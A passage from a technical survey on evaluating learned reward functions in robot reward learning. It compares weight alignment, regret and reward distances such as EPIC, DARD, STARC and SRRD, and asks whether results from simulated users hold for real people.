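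Two theorems describe how bad this can get. The first is that if the estimated weights are not exactly aligned with the true ones, there is no upper limit on the regret, however close to 1 the alignment is. Suppose the robot chooses between two trajectories, and the first is better by 11k on one feature and worse by 10k on the other. With true weights (0.5, 0.5), the first trajectory is better by 0.5k. With estimate A it looks worse by 1.6k, so the robot picks the second and loses 0.5k. The alignment is 0.98 whatever the value of k, but the loss is 0.5 when k = 1 and 500 when k = 1,000.

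The second theorem is that even if an estimate earns nearly all the available reward in the training situation, its relative reward can be as low as 0 in some test situations. The car that learned the wrong weight for distance on an empty road is an example of this problem.

Both theorems describe worst cases, and the first needs trajectories whose features can differ without limit. A short calculation shows what happens when they can't. The learned trajectory is at least as good as the true best one under the learned weights, and it follows that

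regret ≤ ‖w − w′‖ × ‖φ(T_true) − φ(T_learned)‖

where φ(T) is the list of a trajectory's features. So a small weight error is costly only if it makes the robot switch to a very different trajectory. In the lorry scene, the feature lists of the two options are 0.64 apart, and a weight error as large as that of estimates A and B could cost at most 0.09. In scene 1 of the robot example, the same weight error cost 0.52, which means that the features of the two paths differed by at least 3.7.

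Wilde and Alonso-Mora then tested how often the measures disagree in ordinary problems. They used a navigation task with three features, the driving simulation with four features that appears in many reward-learning studies, and a task with eight features in which a robot arm serves drinks. For each task they drew 100 random weight vectors, picked some of them as true users, and treated all 100 as estimates that a learner might have produced. They repeated this with 40 random seeds, which gave 1,000 combinations of user and situation. For each combination they calculated the Pearson correlation between measures, which is 1 when two measures lie on a rising straight line and 0 when they have no linear relationship.

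| Task | Alignment and relative reward: mean (lowest to highest) | Training and test relative reward: mean (lowest to highest) |
|---|---|---|
| Navigation | 0.41 (−0.30 to 0.96) | 0.44 (−0.50 to 0.97) |
| Driving | 0.45 (−0.39 to 0.96) | 0.48 (−0.57 to 0.90) |
| Serving drinks | 0.45 (−0.06 to 0.87) | 0.80 (−0.21 to 1.00) |

The averages combine very different cases. For some users, alignment predicted the collected reward almost perfectly. For others, nearly every estimate with an alignment above 0.5 was close to optimal, so alignment understated the robot's performance. In one of the navigation cases alignment overstated it, and estimates with an alignment of about 0.95 had a normalised relative reward below 0.25.

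Relative reward carried over from training to test situations much better in the drink-serving task than in the others, although some combinations had a negative correlation even there. Rank correlations, which don't assume a linear relationship, were also higher for driving (0.76 on average). A researcher who only wants to know which of two estimates is better may therefore find a training score more useful than they would expect from the figure of 0.48.

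The estimates in these experiments were random rather than learned, so they ranged from very good to very bad. A real learner's estimates after 40 queries would mostly be good, and the correlation among them could be different. The experiments still show that neither family of measures can replace the other.

### EPIC: comparing reward functions directly

When the reward is a neural network, there is no short list of weights to align, so the standard approach is to train a robot on the learned reward and measure how much true reward it earns. Gleave and colleagues call this the rollout method and point out that a good reward looks bad if training fails, and that a bad reward can look good. Suppose a user prefers outcome A to B and B to C, but the system has learned to prefer A to C and C to B. The robot goes to A, as it should, but if A later becomes unavailable, it goes to C, which the user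 likes least.

They propose a distance that needs no training, called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison). The calculation has two steps. The first, canonicalisation, converts each reward function to a standard form in which shaping has no effect:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

S and S′ are states and A is an action, all drawn at random, and E is the average over those draws. The formula subtracts the average reward for leaving s, adds the discounted average reward for leaving s′, and corrects for the overall average.

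We can check this on a reward that is only shaping, γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). If m is the average potential, the average reward for leaving s is γm − Φ(s), so subtracting it cancels the −Φ(s). The discounted average reward for leaving s′ is γ²m − γΦ(s′), so adding it cancels the γΦ(s′). The last term removes the remaining multiples of m, so the result is 0 for every transition.

The second step takes a large set of transitions and calculates the Pearson correlation ρ between the two canonical rewards. The distance is

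D = √((1 − ρ) / 2)

The correlation-based distance between two rewards is 0 if they are equivalent, about 0.71 if they are uncorrelated and 1 if they are exact opposites. Because correlation doesn't depend on scale, the distance between a reward and the same reward doubled is 0.

A grid of nine squares illustrates EPIC's advantage over rollouts. Gleave and colleagues defined one reward that favours walking along a path and another with a cliff beside the path. If the robot's steps always succeed, the best route is the same for both, so the rewards could look equivalent in rollouts, but the EPIC distance between them is 0.27. If the robot sometimes slips, the best behaviour under the cliff reward is to keep well away from the edge, even if that incurs a small penalty.

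Gleave and colleagues also proved that the EPIC distance limits regret. If the robot follows the best behaviour for reward B when the true reward is A, its regret is at most

16 × K × ‖R_A‖ × D / (1 − γ)

Here ‖R_A‖ measures the overall size of the true reward, and K is large if the transitions used to compute the distance under-represent those the robot makes. The guarantee is useful mainly as D approaches 0. With γ = 0.99, the distance is multiplied by 1,600 as well as by K and ‖R_A‖, so a distance of 0.05 guarantees very little.

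In practice the EPIC distance did better than its guarantee suggests. The researchers trained reward models in a maze where a point must travel around a wall to reach a goal. They then trained a new robot on each learned reward, both in the same maze and in one with the wall moved. The table gives the EPIC distance from the true reward for two sets of transitions, one from random movement and the other from a mixture of random and expert movement.

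| Reward used for training | EPIC, random | EPIC, mixed | True reward earned, same maze | True reward earned, changed maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0 | 0 | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Learned from numerical labels | 0.04 | 0.03 | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| Learned from comparisons | 0.07 | 0.06 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| Learned from demonstrations, states only | 0.57 | 0.40 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| Learned from demonstrations, states and actions | 0.78 | 0.89 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
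| "Mirage" | 0.02 | 0.40 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

Small distances went with good performance for all four learned rewards, including in the changed maze, which was not used to learn them. Results from that maze also show the weakness of rollouts. Robots trained on the comparison-based reward earned more true reward there than robots trained on the true reward itself, which can only happen if training on the true reward failed to find the best behaviour.

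Testing a learned reward only on familiar behaviour can miss its flaws. The algorithm that learns rewards from demonstrations trains a robot alongside the reward, and that robot did well in the original maze, earning −5.4 and −5.1. A new robot trained from scratch on the finished reward failed because it made transitions that the first robot had not.

Gleave and colleagues designed the Mirage reward to make the EPIC distance misleadingly small. It matches the true reward everywhere except near one remote spot, where it is higher than at the real goal. Random movement rarely reaches that spot, so the distance is 0.02, smaller than for any of the learned rewards. The distance rises to 0.40 with the mixed set of transitions, which includes more of the area behind the wall. An EPIC value therefore depends on where the transitions came from, and researchers need to report that too.

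### DARD: leaving out impossible transitions

EPIC averages over transitions between any two states, including pairs that no single action could connect. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a home robot that teleports across a room. A learned reward has had no training data on such transitions, so the values it gives them are more or less arbitrary, but EPIC still uses them to compute its distance.

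Their alternative, DARD (Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance), uses a model of the environment's dynamics, meaning a model that predicts the next state from the current state and action. The standard form becomes

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S″) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S′, A, S″)]

Now S′ is a state the robot could reach from s, and S″ is one it could reach from s′. The second step, the Pearson distance, stays the same.

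In a simulation where a robot had to avoid bouncing balls, Wulfe and colleagues trained a reward model on numerical labels. Robots trained with this model earned at least as much true reward as robots trained with the true reward itself. Yet the model's EPIC distance from the true reward was 0.69, close to the value for unrelated rewards, while its DARD distance was 0.03. To confirm that the EPIC distance was high because the model had not been trained on impossible transitions, they trained another model that included them, and its EPIC distance fell to 0.01.

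With a simulated robot arm, EPIC ranked two learned rewards in the wrong order. Robots earned 82 with a reward learned from labels and only 33 with one learned from comparisons, yet the comparison-based reward had a slightly smaller EPIC distance from the true reward (0.165 against 0.182). DARD ranked them correctly, but its distances of 0.050 for labels and 0.064 for comparisons differed little given the large difference in performance.

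EPIC suits a reward that has to work under different dynamics after training, as long as the reward's values for unfamiliar transitions are trustworthy, while DARD assumes that the dynamics will stay much the same. Wulfe and colleagues also found that DARD works poorly when all nearby transitions have almost the same reward, because noise in the learned reward then dominates the comparison. This happens, for example, when a robot takes very small time steps.

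### STARC: bounds on regret from both sides

Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, ask what a distance between rewards should guarantee. They consider two rewards the same if ranking all policies (rules for choosing an action in each state) by average total reward gives the same order under both. Subtracting one reward from the other doesn't show whether they are the same in this sense. Multiplying a reward by a thousand changes its values greatly without changing the order of policies, while negating a tiny reward barely changes its values but reverses the order.

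STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison) is a family of distances with three steps:

1. Convert each reward to a standard form that removes shaping. This step also averages over the possible outcomes of each action, since a reward of 10 or 0 with equal chances gives the same expected total as a certain 5.
2. Divide each result by its overall size, which removes the scale.
3. Measure the distance between the two results.

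One way to carry out step 1 uses the formula

C(R)(s, a, s′) = E[R(s, a, S′) − V(s) + γV(S′)]

where S′ is a random outcome of action a in state s, and V(s) is the total future reward that some fixed policy, such as acting at random, would earn from s.

Skalse and colleagues call a distance sound if a small value guarantees low regret. Suppose that the learned reward R₂ rates policy π₂ at least as high as π₁. Soundness means that switching from π₁ to π₂ can lose only a limited amount of the true reward R₁:

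J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≤ U × (max J₁ − min J₁) × d(R₁, R₂)

Here d is the distance and U is a constant for the environment. If the true reward of the possible policies ranges from 0 to 100 and U × d is 0.05, switching to any policy that scores higher under the learned reward lowers the true reward by at most 5. Because this limit covers every such switch, it applies even if the robot never finds the best policy.

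A distance is complete if the opposite also holds, meaning that a large value guarantees that high regret is possible. For some pair of policies that the learned reward ranks the wrong way round or as equal, the loss is at least

L × (max J₁ − min J₁) × d(R₁, R₂)

with another constant L. Soundness rules out false reassurance, and completeness rules out false alarms. All STARC distances have both properties, and any other distance that has both must agree with them up to constant factors.

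By this standard EPIC is neither sound nor complete. Its bound is correct, but it compares the loss with the size of the reward function instead of the amount of reward at stake. A reward function can contain large numbers that are the same for every policy, and a loss of 1 point looks minor next to them even if 1 point was all the robot could have gained. Skalse and colleagues also show that impossible transitions can still influence DARD, so two rewards that order all policies identically can have a DARD distance above 0.

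The experiment compared 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments with 32 states and four actions. The correlation with regret was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for the STARC distance that uses the formula above. Changing how steps 2 and 3 measure size raised the STARC correlation to 0.873. The improvement over EPIC and DARD is moderate, considering how much stronger STARC's theoretical guarantees are.

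The distance is harder to compute in larger environments, because V and the averages must be estimated from samples. In a test with a robot arm, a shaped copy of the true reward had an estimated distance of 0.90, although its actual distance is 0. The estimate for the exact opposite of the true reward was 1.71. The estimates put the five rewards in the test in the expected order, so they were useful for ranking, but nobody could have told from the 0.90 that the shaped copy was equivalent to the true reward.

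### The problem of missing transitions

Estimating V also takes time, and a major reason for comparing rewards directly was to avoid computationally intensive training. Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, raise this objection to STARC and keep using averages over samples. They are concerned that real data sets contain only a small part of the transitions these averages require. A 10 × 10 grid has 100 states and at least 10,000 conceivable transitions, but a robot that moves one square at a time can make fewer than 400 of them.

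The usual way to estimate EPIC divides each sum by the number of transitions there would be if none were missing, so when some are missing, the shaping no longer cancels. In a small example with eight states, Nyanhongo and colleagues calculated the canonical reward of one transition 1,000 times with different random shaping, which should not have changed the result. The standard deviation was 0 with complete data, 2.84 with a third of the transitions missing, and 7.36 with 77% missing.

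Their distance, SRRD (Sparsity Resilient Reward Distance), adds terms to the standard form:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S₁) − R(s, A, S₂) − γR(S₃, A, S₄) + γ²R(S₁, A, S₅) − γR(S₂, A, S₆) + γR(S₃, A, S₆) − γ²R(S₄, A, S₅)]

S₁ contains states that follow s′, and S₂ contains states that follow s. S₃ contains all the starting states in the data, and S₄ contains the states that follow them. S₅ and S₆ contain the states that follow those in S₁ and S₂, respectively. The first three averages resemble EPIC's but use states that are connected in the data. Alone, they would leave some shaping, which the last four averages cancel. Most of the terms involve transitions that are likely to be in the data.

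If M is the largest potential and Z is the largest true reward, the ratio of leftover shaping to the size of the canonical reward is at most M/(3Z) for SRRD, 2M/(3Z) for DARD and M/Z for EPIC. These bounds assume that the data include nearly all the transitions that follow the normal course of the environment. Because they are upper bounds, they don't prove that SRRD is more accurate in every case.

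Nyanhongo and colleagues compared samples from a reward with samples from a shaped copy of it, in a 20 × 20 grid and a version of the bouncing-ball task. The correct distance between the two rewards is 0, and SRRD came closest to it when data were scarce. When the robot could move only to neighbouring squares, EPIC did barely better than a plain correlation without canonicalisation.

A measure that always returned 0 would pass this test perfectly. A second experiment tested whether the distances could tell reward functions apart. The researchers used each distance to identify which of several agents a reward function had come from, in seven settings that included StarCraft II and hospital records. SRRD was significantly more accurate than EPIC in 22 of 28 comparisons and than DARD in 24. With hand-written rewards in StarCraft II, for example, it identified the agent 77% of the time, compared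 with 67% for EPIC and 70% for DARD. However, a distance that identifies agents accurately may not predict regret well, and the experiments did not include STARC.

### Which measures to report

For a reward with a short list of weights, a study should report alignment together with either regret or relative reward, because each detects errors that the other misses. If both alignment and regret are high, a small error in the weights leads to very different behaviour. If both are low, the test situations are probably too easy, or the badly learned feature doesn't matter in them. If the learner keeps probabilities over possible weights, the probability of the true weights is useful too, because it shows whether the learner's uncertainty is appropriate. A study can also check how well the learned reward predicts held-out answers, which doesn't require knowing the true reward.

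When the learned reward is a neural network, a reward distance replaces alignment as the measure. Evaluators should state which transitions they used to compute the distance and whether those transitions include states that a badly trained robot might reach. Training a new robot from scratch on the learned reward is still worthwhile, because the distances are estimates and their guarantees are loose.

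Measuring regret requires several test situations, separate from those in the queries. If an error in the weights causes bad behaviour in one situation out of 20, five random test situations would miss it 77% of the time, and 50 would miss it 8% of the time. Even when a test catches the failure, averaging could hide it, so the worst result should be reported too. Wilde and Alonso-Mora suggest deliberately searching for situations in which the learned reward does badly, which could put a bound on the error in untested situations.

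A test needs situations in which poor weights lead to worse behaviour, not just a large number of situations. In two of the five driving situations that Wilde and Alonso-Mora plotted, almost any weights gave near-optimal behaviour for four of the five users. Adding more situations like those would raise every method's score without separating good methods from bad ones. A simple check is to run random weights through the same test and report their regret as a baseline. If random weights do as well as the learned ones in a situation, that situation provides no evidence that the system has learned anything.

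## Whether results with simulated users hold for people

Researchers often argue that if method X recovered rewards more accurately than method Y from simulated users, it will do the same with real ones. This argument tacitly assumes that people answer roughly as the choice model predicts.

A rough match is enough, because people can differ from simulated users in many ways without changing which method is better. The argument fails when a difference hurts one method more than the other, for instance because one relies on a kind of answer that people are bad at giving.

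### Testing a formula against itself

In a matched simulation, the same formula produces the simulated user's answers and interprets them, so the learner cannot misinterpret them. Using such a simulation to show that the method interprets people's answers correctly is therefore circular.

The feature questions of Basu and colleagues make a good example. After each comparison, their system asks which feature was most responsible for the preference. It interprets the reply with a second choice model:

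P(feature i) ∝ exp(β_f × wᵢ × |Φᵢ(A) − Φᵢ(B)|)

Here wᵢ is the weight of feature i, Φᵢ(A) is its total over trajectory A, and β_f is the rationality coefficient for feature questions. A feature is a likely answer if the user cares about it and the two trajectories differ in it.

The earlier choice was between overtaking a lorry (speed 0.9, distance 0.3) and staying behind it (0.5, 0.8). For a cautious passenger with weights (0.3, 0.7), speed contributes 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12 to the difference between the options and distance contributes 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35. With β_f = 2.5, a simulated passenger with these weights names distance 64% of the time.

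Suppose a real passenger with the same weights always names speed, because overtaking is the most noticeable thing on the screen. If the learner is deciding between these weights and those of a fast driver, (0.8, 0.2), each answer of "speed" multiplies the odds of the fast driver by 1.76. The passenger's choice to stay behind the lorry favours the true weights, but with the same β it multiplies their odds by only 1.75. The two answers nearly cancel out, so the system learns almost nothing from the passenger. Plain comparisons would have worked better for this person, but matched simulations could not show this, however many were run.

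A matched simulation still tests the rest of the method, such as whether it picks informative queries and whether 20 answers are enough. It shows that the method will recover people's rewards better if they answer the way the simulated user does, but only data from people can show whether they answer that way.

### Feature questions in simulation and in the laboratory

Basu and colleagues tested their method with both simulated users and people. In the simulation, they measured plain comparisons against comparisons plus feature questions, using 20 sets of true weights and up to 40 queries. From 7,000 prepared queries, the system chose the one expected to rule out the most candidate weights. Every trajectory in a query was the best for some plausible reward function, so the user was in effect comparing reward functions.

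The researchers scored the learner in four ways: the probability it gave to the true weights, the total probability it gave to all weights close to them (a dot product above 0.9), the alignment of its best guess, and its regret in test situations. With oracle users, feature questions did significantly better on all four. The difference was clearest for the probability of the true weights (F = 374) and least clear for alignment (F = 4.9, p = 0.02). An F statistic compares the difference between methods with the unexplained variation, so feature questions improved the probability of the true weights more reliably than the alignment of the best guess.

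The two methods used the same number of queries, but the richer method collected more answers. A query with a feature question asks for two answers, and the second has seven options. The richer method should therefore have some advantage when the user always answers correctly.

#### What the pilot changed

In the pilot with a few real users described earlier, the estimated β for comparisons was 1.6 without feature questions and 5.65 with them. When the rewards of two trajectories differ by 0.5, a user with the lower β would choose the one with the higher reward 69% of the time, and a user with the higher β would do so 94% of the time.

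Here the method seems to have changed how well people answered. A simulation with a fixed β could not have shown this, because giving every method the same simulated users assumes that the method has no effect on the quality of the answers.

The two values are rough because the pilot was small. The researchers also had to estimate each user's true weights before they could estimate β. If those estimates were wrong, some correct answers would have looked like mistakes and β would have come out too low.

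They then repeated the simulation with noise levels that followed the pilot, and feature questions again did better on all four measures. The simulated users of the richer method now also made fewer mistakes in their comparisons, so the gain could have come from the feature answers, the more accurate comparisons, or both. The oracle experiment shows that feature answers help when comparisons are equally accurate, but the noisy experiment cannot separate the two effects. Its p-values (all below 0.0001) add little, because a researcher can make almost any difference significant by running more simulations.

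#### "I don't know"

People may be unable to say which feature mattered, so the researchers also simulated users who could skip that question. These users skipped whenever the choice model gave every feature nearly the same probability. With seven features, this meant that all seven probabilities were within 0.066 of 0.143, the value for an even split. The 0.066 threshold came from a second pilot.

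As described earlier, allowing skips helped in a test with one true reward, but building them into the learner's model did more harm than good. The total probability of weights close to the truth also rose with skips, from 0.6 to at least 0.8, but fell to 0.23 when the learner took skips into account in choosing its queries, about as bad as asking no feature questions.

The finding had a practical use. When the researchers moved on to real participants, they let them skip feature questions.

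#### Ten people

The ten participants were students with at least a year of driving experience, and each answered 20 queries with each method. When they compared their two learned rewards in ten new driving situations, they chose the behaviour from the richer method 74% of the time.

Participants also rated every trajectory on four statements: that it matched what they wanted, that it was what they would expect, that they would like to ride in the car, and that it combined safety and efficiency in the right way. The richer method scored significantly higher on all four (F between 10.0 and 15.1, p ≤ 0.01). Afterwards, they gave an average of 6.3 out of 7 to the statement that feature questions had improved their ability to compare trajectories. This fits the higher β in the pilot, although people can misjudge their own accuracy.

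The roughly 200 ratings for each statement and the 100 choices all came from ten people. A participant's ten choices are not independent, because they all compare the same two learned rewards. If the plain method happened to learn one person's reward badly, that person would probably reject it in most situations. An overall figure of 74% could mean that everyone chose the richer method about seven times in ten, or that seven people always chose it and the other three almost never did.

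If the 100 choices were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 65% to 83%. If choices by the same person had a correlation of 0.3 (a figure picked for illustration), the 100 choices would contain as much information as 27 independent ones, and the interval would widen to 57% to 91%. The richer method is probably better for people like these, but the size of its advantage is uncertain.

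The simulation correctly predicted which method would win. It could not predict by how much, because the simulated score was closeness to known weights and the human score was a choice between two trajectories.

### Agreement on scores and agreement on rankings

A simulation can be wrong about how well each method will do with people and still be right about which is best. The ranking matters most to a researcher choosing between methods, but someone deciding whether a robot is good enough to use also needs accurate scores.

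*Preference Transformer* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2023) compared three ways of learning a reward, each with two kinds of teacher. The simplest reward model scores each moment of a clip separately. Another takes earlier moments into account but gives every moment equal weight in the total. The paper's own model, Preference Transformer, also takes earlier moments into account, and it learns which moments matter most, such as a robot falling over.

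The scripted teacher was an oracle that always preferred the three-second clip with the higher task reward, as calculated by the benchmark's reward function. The human teachers were the researchers themselves. The table gives average scores over eight runs. For the maze, walking and hopping tasks, 0 is the level of random behaviour and 100 is the level of an expert. For the robot arm, the score is the percentage of successes.

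| Tasks | Teacher | Moments scored separately | Memory, equal weights | Preference Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot in a maze | Scripted | 26 | 39 | 50 |
| | Human | 20 | 24 | 49 |
| Walking and hopping | Scripted | 80 | 86 | 80 |
| | Human | 62 | 71 | 84 |
| Robot arm | Scripted | 77 | 73 | 78 |
| | Human | 73 | 69 | 75 |

The models rank in the same order with scripted and human teachers, both in the maze and on the robot arm. In the maze, however, Preference Transformer leads the next best model by 11 points with the scripted teacher and by 25 with the human teachers, so a researcher who used only the scripted teacher would have underestimated its advantage.

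For walking and hopping, the model with equal weights comes first with the scripted teacher, and Preference Transformer comes first with people. This reversal depends on one of the four data sets, on which Preference Transformer scored 39 with the scripted teacher, with a standard deviation of 29 between runs. Without that data set, Preference Transformer would average 94 with the scripted teacher and the equal-weight model 85, so Preference Transformer would come first with both teachers. There is therefore fairly strong evidence that scores differ between the teachers, but only weak evidence of a reversal, which would undermine simulated tests.

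#### Why the teachers disagreed

Kim and colleagues also had human and scripted teachers judge the same pairs of clips, and found that the two disagreed often on all the tasks. In one pair from the maze, the script chose the clip in which the robot was closer to the goal, although the robot had flipped over. The human teacher chose the other clip. In a walking task, the script similarly did not account for the robot falling.

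The human teachers followed written instructions to mark down a robot that had fallen, even if it had got further than the other one. The task reward left this out, so the human and scripted teachers were working towards somewhat different goals. The resulting disagreements were not errors in the usual sense, and adding random mistakes to the scripted teacher would not have made it more like the human ones.

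This also makes the scores in the table harder to interpret, because the researchers calculated them from the task reward or from task success. A robot that learned exactly what the human teachers wanted could score lower for being careful. The researchers therefore compared the trained robots directly in the maze, without knowing which model had produced each trajectory, and preferred the robots trained with Preference Transformer.

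The teachers were researchers, which is a limitation because they know the tasks far better than most users would. However, all three models learned from the same human answers, so the teachers had less opportunity to favour one model. Kim and colleagues concluded that benchmarks with synthetic preferences, including B-Pref, may not be enough to evaluate these methods.

#### A case with a small gap

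The simulated and human results were much closer in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor, 2026). Its method, R4, learns from ratings instead of comparisons. A person watches one clip at a time and puts it in a category such as "bad", "neutral" or "good". The system takes one clip from each category, ranks the clips by predicted reward, and adjusts the reward model to reduce the mean squared difference between ranks and ratings. If three clips have ratings of 1, 2 and 0 but predicted ranks of 0, 2 and 1, the loss is (1 + 0 + 1) / 3, or 0.67.

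R4 did better than RbRL, an earlier rating-based method, on three simulated control tasks when the ratings were simulated and followed the true reward without errors. The researchers then recruited eight people. Seven rated clips of Reacher, in which an arm must touch a target, and six rated clips of Hopper, in which a one-legged robot must hop forward. They used 100 ratings per person for each task.

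The human ratings were far less tidy than the simulated ones. Participants could choose their own scale, and they used between four and 12 categories. Some categories contained only one clip, and people often gave different ratings to clips with nearly the same true reward. R4 still won on both tasks:

| Task | R4, average final reward | RbRL, average final reward | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | −27.7 | −44.6 | 0.005 |
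| Hopper | 1,410 | 724 | 0.006 |

On Reacher, which was also one of the simulated tasks, R4 learned only slightly better from simulated ratings than from human ones. The ranking of the methods also held with human ratings.

The study's conditions made it easier for participants to give good feedback. The researchers told them to rank staying near the target throughout above reaching it several times, and that above reaching it once. Participants were therefore judging progress towards the researchers' goal rather than expressing their own wishes. They could replay clips, and the instructions encouraged them to skip any they were unsure about, which probably removed some of the hardest judgements. Seven of the eight participants worked in computing, three of them in reinforcement learning.

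Participants also reported a low workload on the NASA-TLX questionnaire, with an average of 2.05 on a scale from 1 to 7. Mental demand and effort were both 2.29, physical demand was 1.57, and the feeling of being hurried was 1.71. The researchers added the questionnaire partway through, so the first three participants did not fill it in. No participants compared clips in this study, so the scores do not show whether rating clips is easier than comparing them.

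Researchers often skip even such small studies. Kharyal and colleagues cite a review of work on preference-based reinforcement learning from 2012 to 2024, which found that researchers had tested fewer than half of the proposed algorithms on people other than themselves.

### Random noise and systematic error

R4 tolerated untidy ratings well, and a short calculation shows which kinds of untidiness it can tolerate. Suppose that a clip's rating c varies randomly around an average μ, and the reward model gives the clip a predicted rank of R̂. The expected squared error is

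E[(R̂ − c)²] = (R̂ − μ)² + Var(c)

The variance does not depend on the reward model, so the error is smallest when R̂ = μ. In other words, the model learns the average rating. It will put the clips in the right order as long as better clips get higher ratings on average, even if many individual ratings are wrong. (The calculation leaves aside the way R4 samples its clips.)

For example, people might rate a clumsy clip 0 or 1 with equal probability, and a skilful clip 1 or 2. The averages are 0.5 and 1.5, so enough ratings will put the clips in the right order. But if speed impresses people, a fast, unstable clip might average 1.6 and a slow, precise one 1.2. More ratings will then increase the learner's confidence in the wrong order.

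Random errors mostly slow learning, whereas systematic errors can lead a method to learn the wrong reward. A simulated user with a lower β makes more random errors, so lowering β tests only whether a method can tolerate random errors.

#### Misjudging how rational people are

*Which* value of β the learner assumes still matters, and mistakes in the two directions are not equally costly. In a simulated grid world, the researchers behind *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* found that assuming too high a β did much more damage than assuming too low a one. They explain this with a simple bound. If a person chooses an option whose true reward is lower than that of the best option by Δ, then

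P(choice | true reward) ≤ exp(−β × Δ)

where β is the learner's assumed value. With Δ = 1, the limit is 0.37 for β = 1 but only 0.007 for β = 5, which is why an overconfident learner can almost rule out the truth after a slip. If the person never errs, the true reward fits the answers at least as well as any other, whatever β the learner assumes.

The researchers found this advantage of a low β when they measured regret. Underestimating β increased the squared error in the weights, but it barely worsened the robot's behaviour.

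They also simulated people with systematic biases, without giving the learner any information about the biases. Some were short-sighted, some judged an experience by its most intense moment, and some were too optimistic about what would happen next. Fitting β to these users' demonstrations reduced regret for the first two biases, even though no value of β describes such users correctly. For users with both biases, regret fell from 0.37 with the default β of 1 to 0.11 with a fitted β. A learner given the exact biases reached 0.05.

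Fitting β did not help with optimism. When the bias was strong, every candidate reward explained the user's behaviour about equally badly, so a better estimate of the noise could not identify the right one. A low β makes the learner more cautious about such evidence but doesn't help it infer what the person meant.

The study with seven people, described earlier, supports part of this. Fitting β significantly improved learning from demonstrations (p = 0.02) but not from comparisons (p = 0.34), and the clearest gain came when the system could choose which kind of feedback to ask for (p = 0.0001). These tests treat 35 trials from seven people as independent, the same weakness as with the many ratings from ten drivers.

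The noise assumed in simulated users can also change which type of feedback ranks higher. In the simulations, demonstrations were more informative than comparisons when β was high and less informative when it was low. A researcher who simulated very rational users could therefore recommend demonstrations for people who would teach the robot better with comparisons.

#### Answers that depend on beliefs

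People's answers depend on what they want and on what they think will happen. A passenger who believes the brakes are weak will prefer a car that keeps its distance, even if they don't otherwise care about distance. Most reward-learning systems assume that the person's beliefs about how the world works match the system's model.

In *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning*, Shaheen, West and Zhang ran a randomised trial with 211 participants to test how much such beliefs affect the answers. They asked participants to help plan a route for an elf who wanted to reach a cookie without falling into a hole. Half read that the ground was stable, and the other half that it was slippery near the edges. The goal was the same for everyone, and nobody saw the elf carry out a plan, so they could not correct their beliefs from experience.

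Participants gave feedback by choosing between two routes, dragging points on a route to correct it, and placing obstacles to make the elf change its plan. The researchers measured whether each answer was closer to the best routes for stable ground or those for slippery ground.

The instructions changed how likely people thought the elf was to slip, and those who thought a slip more likely gave more cautious answers. The reported effects add up to a shift of about one standard deviation towards the direct route when people read the "stable" message rather than the "slippery" one. This shift did not differ significantly between the three types of feedback, and it appeared whether the pictures showed dry grass or ice.

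The belief that the researchers measured accounted for only part of the effect, an estimated 0.59 standard deviations with grass and 0.33 with ice. The rest may reflect beliefs that the question didn't measure, or participants doing what they thought the researchers wanted. The researchers had tried to prevent the latter by describing the ground without recommending any route.

A small example shows how a reward learner could use such answers. Suppose each step subtracts 1 point, reaching the cookie adds 10 and a fall subtracts 100. A short route along the edge takes five steps and a safe detour takes nine. If the ground is stable, the short route is worth 5 and the detour 1. Someone who believes there is a 10% chance of falling on the short route values it at about −6 and sensibly chooses the detour.

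If the learner assumes stable ground, the person appears to give up 4 points. With β = 1, a person with the true reward would do this less than 2% of the time. After a few such answers, the learner will infer that the person dislikes edges or enjoys long walks. Asking more people won't help if they all believe the ground is slippery.

The trial by Shaheen and colleagues shows that beliefs shift people's answers, but it does not measure how large the error in a learned reward would be, because they did not train a reward learner. The two messages were also much blunter than most real misunderstandings. Still, the result limits how much switching to comparisons can help. The research on fitting β suggests that comparisons avoid the influence of beliefs when people judge trajectories that have already happened, because they no longer have to predict the outcome. In the elf trial, people compared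 plans whose outcomes they had to imagine, and their beliefs affected comparisons too. Showing people what happened, including any falls, may therefore matter more than changing the type of feedback.

### What simulation does better

Some of these studies provide little evidence from people. Samples of ten drivers, eight raters and seven grid-world players are enough to detect a large advantage, but most improvements to an algorithm are smaller. If people would choose the new method's behaviour 55% of the time, a researcher needs about 780 independent choices to have an 80% chance of detecting that preference. At ten choices per participant, that requires 78 people, or more if each person's choices are correlated, whereas a computer can run thousands of simulated users overnight.

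Simulation also covers a wider range of preferences. Ten students in a user study may all want roughly the same driving style, and a researcher cannot tell from their answers which preferences are missing. With simulated users, the researcher can include a passenger who cares almost entirely about speed and check whether the method fails for that passenger.

Simulated users also let researchers control what goes wrong. The study of β tested whether the correct value matters more for choosing queries or for interpreting the answers. The learner used the correct β for one task, the other, both or neither, and a default β otherwise. When comparisons were much more reliable than demonstrations and the default β underestimated this, the correct β mattered more for choosing queries. When the default was too high for every type of feedback and demonstrations were the most reliable, it mattered more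 for interpreting the answers. Nobody could run this experiment on people, because it requires setting a person's error rate for each type of feedback.

The same control lets researchers test the hidden premise, at least in part. They can build in errors that people are known to make, such as naming the most noticeable feature or believing that the ground is slippery, and leave the learner's formula unchanged. If method X still beats method Y, that is much stronger evidence that it will do so with people than the same result from a matched simulation. Researchers have to learn about those errors from people first, but a small study may be enough, as the pilot with a few drivers revealed that β could change with the type of question.

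## Satisfaction, effort and willingness to reuse

A passenger who has just taught a car can report on more than whether it learned the right reward weights. It helps to separate six measures that researchers often group under "user experience", because a system can score well on one and poorly on another.

| Measure | Definition | Usual evidence |
|---|---|---|
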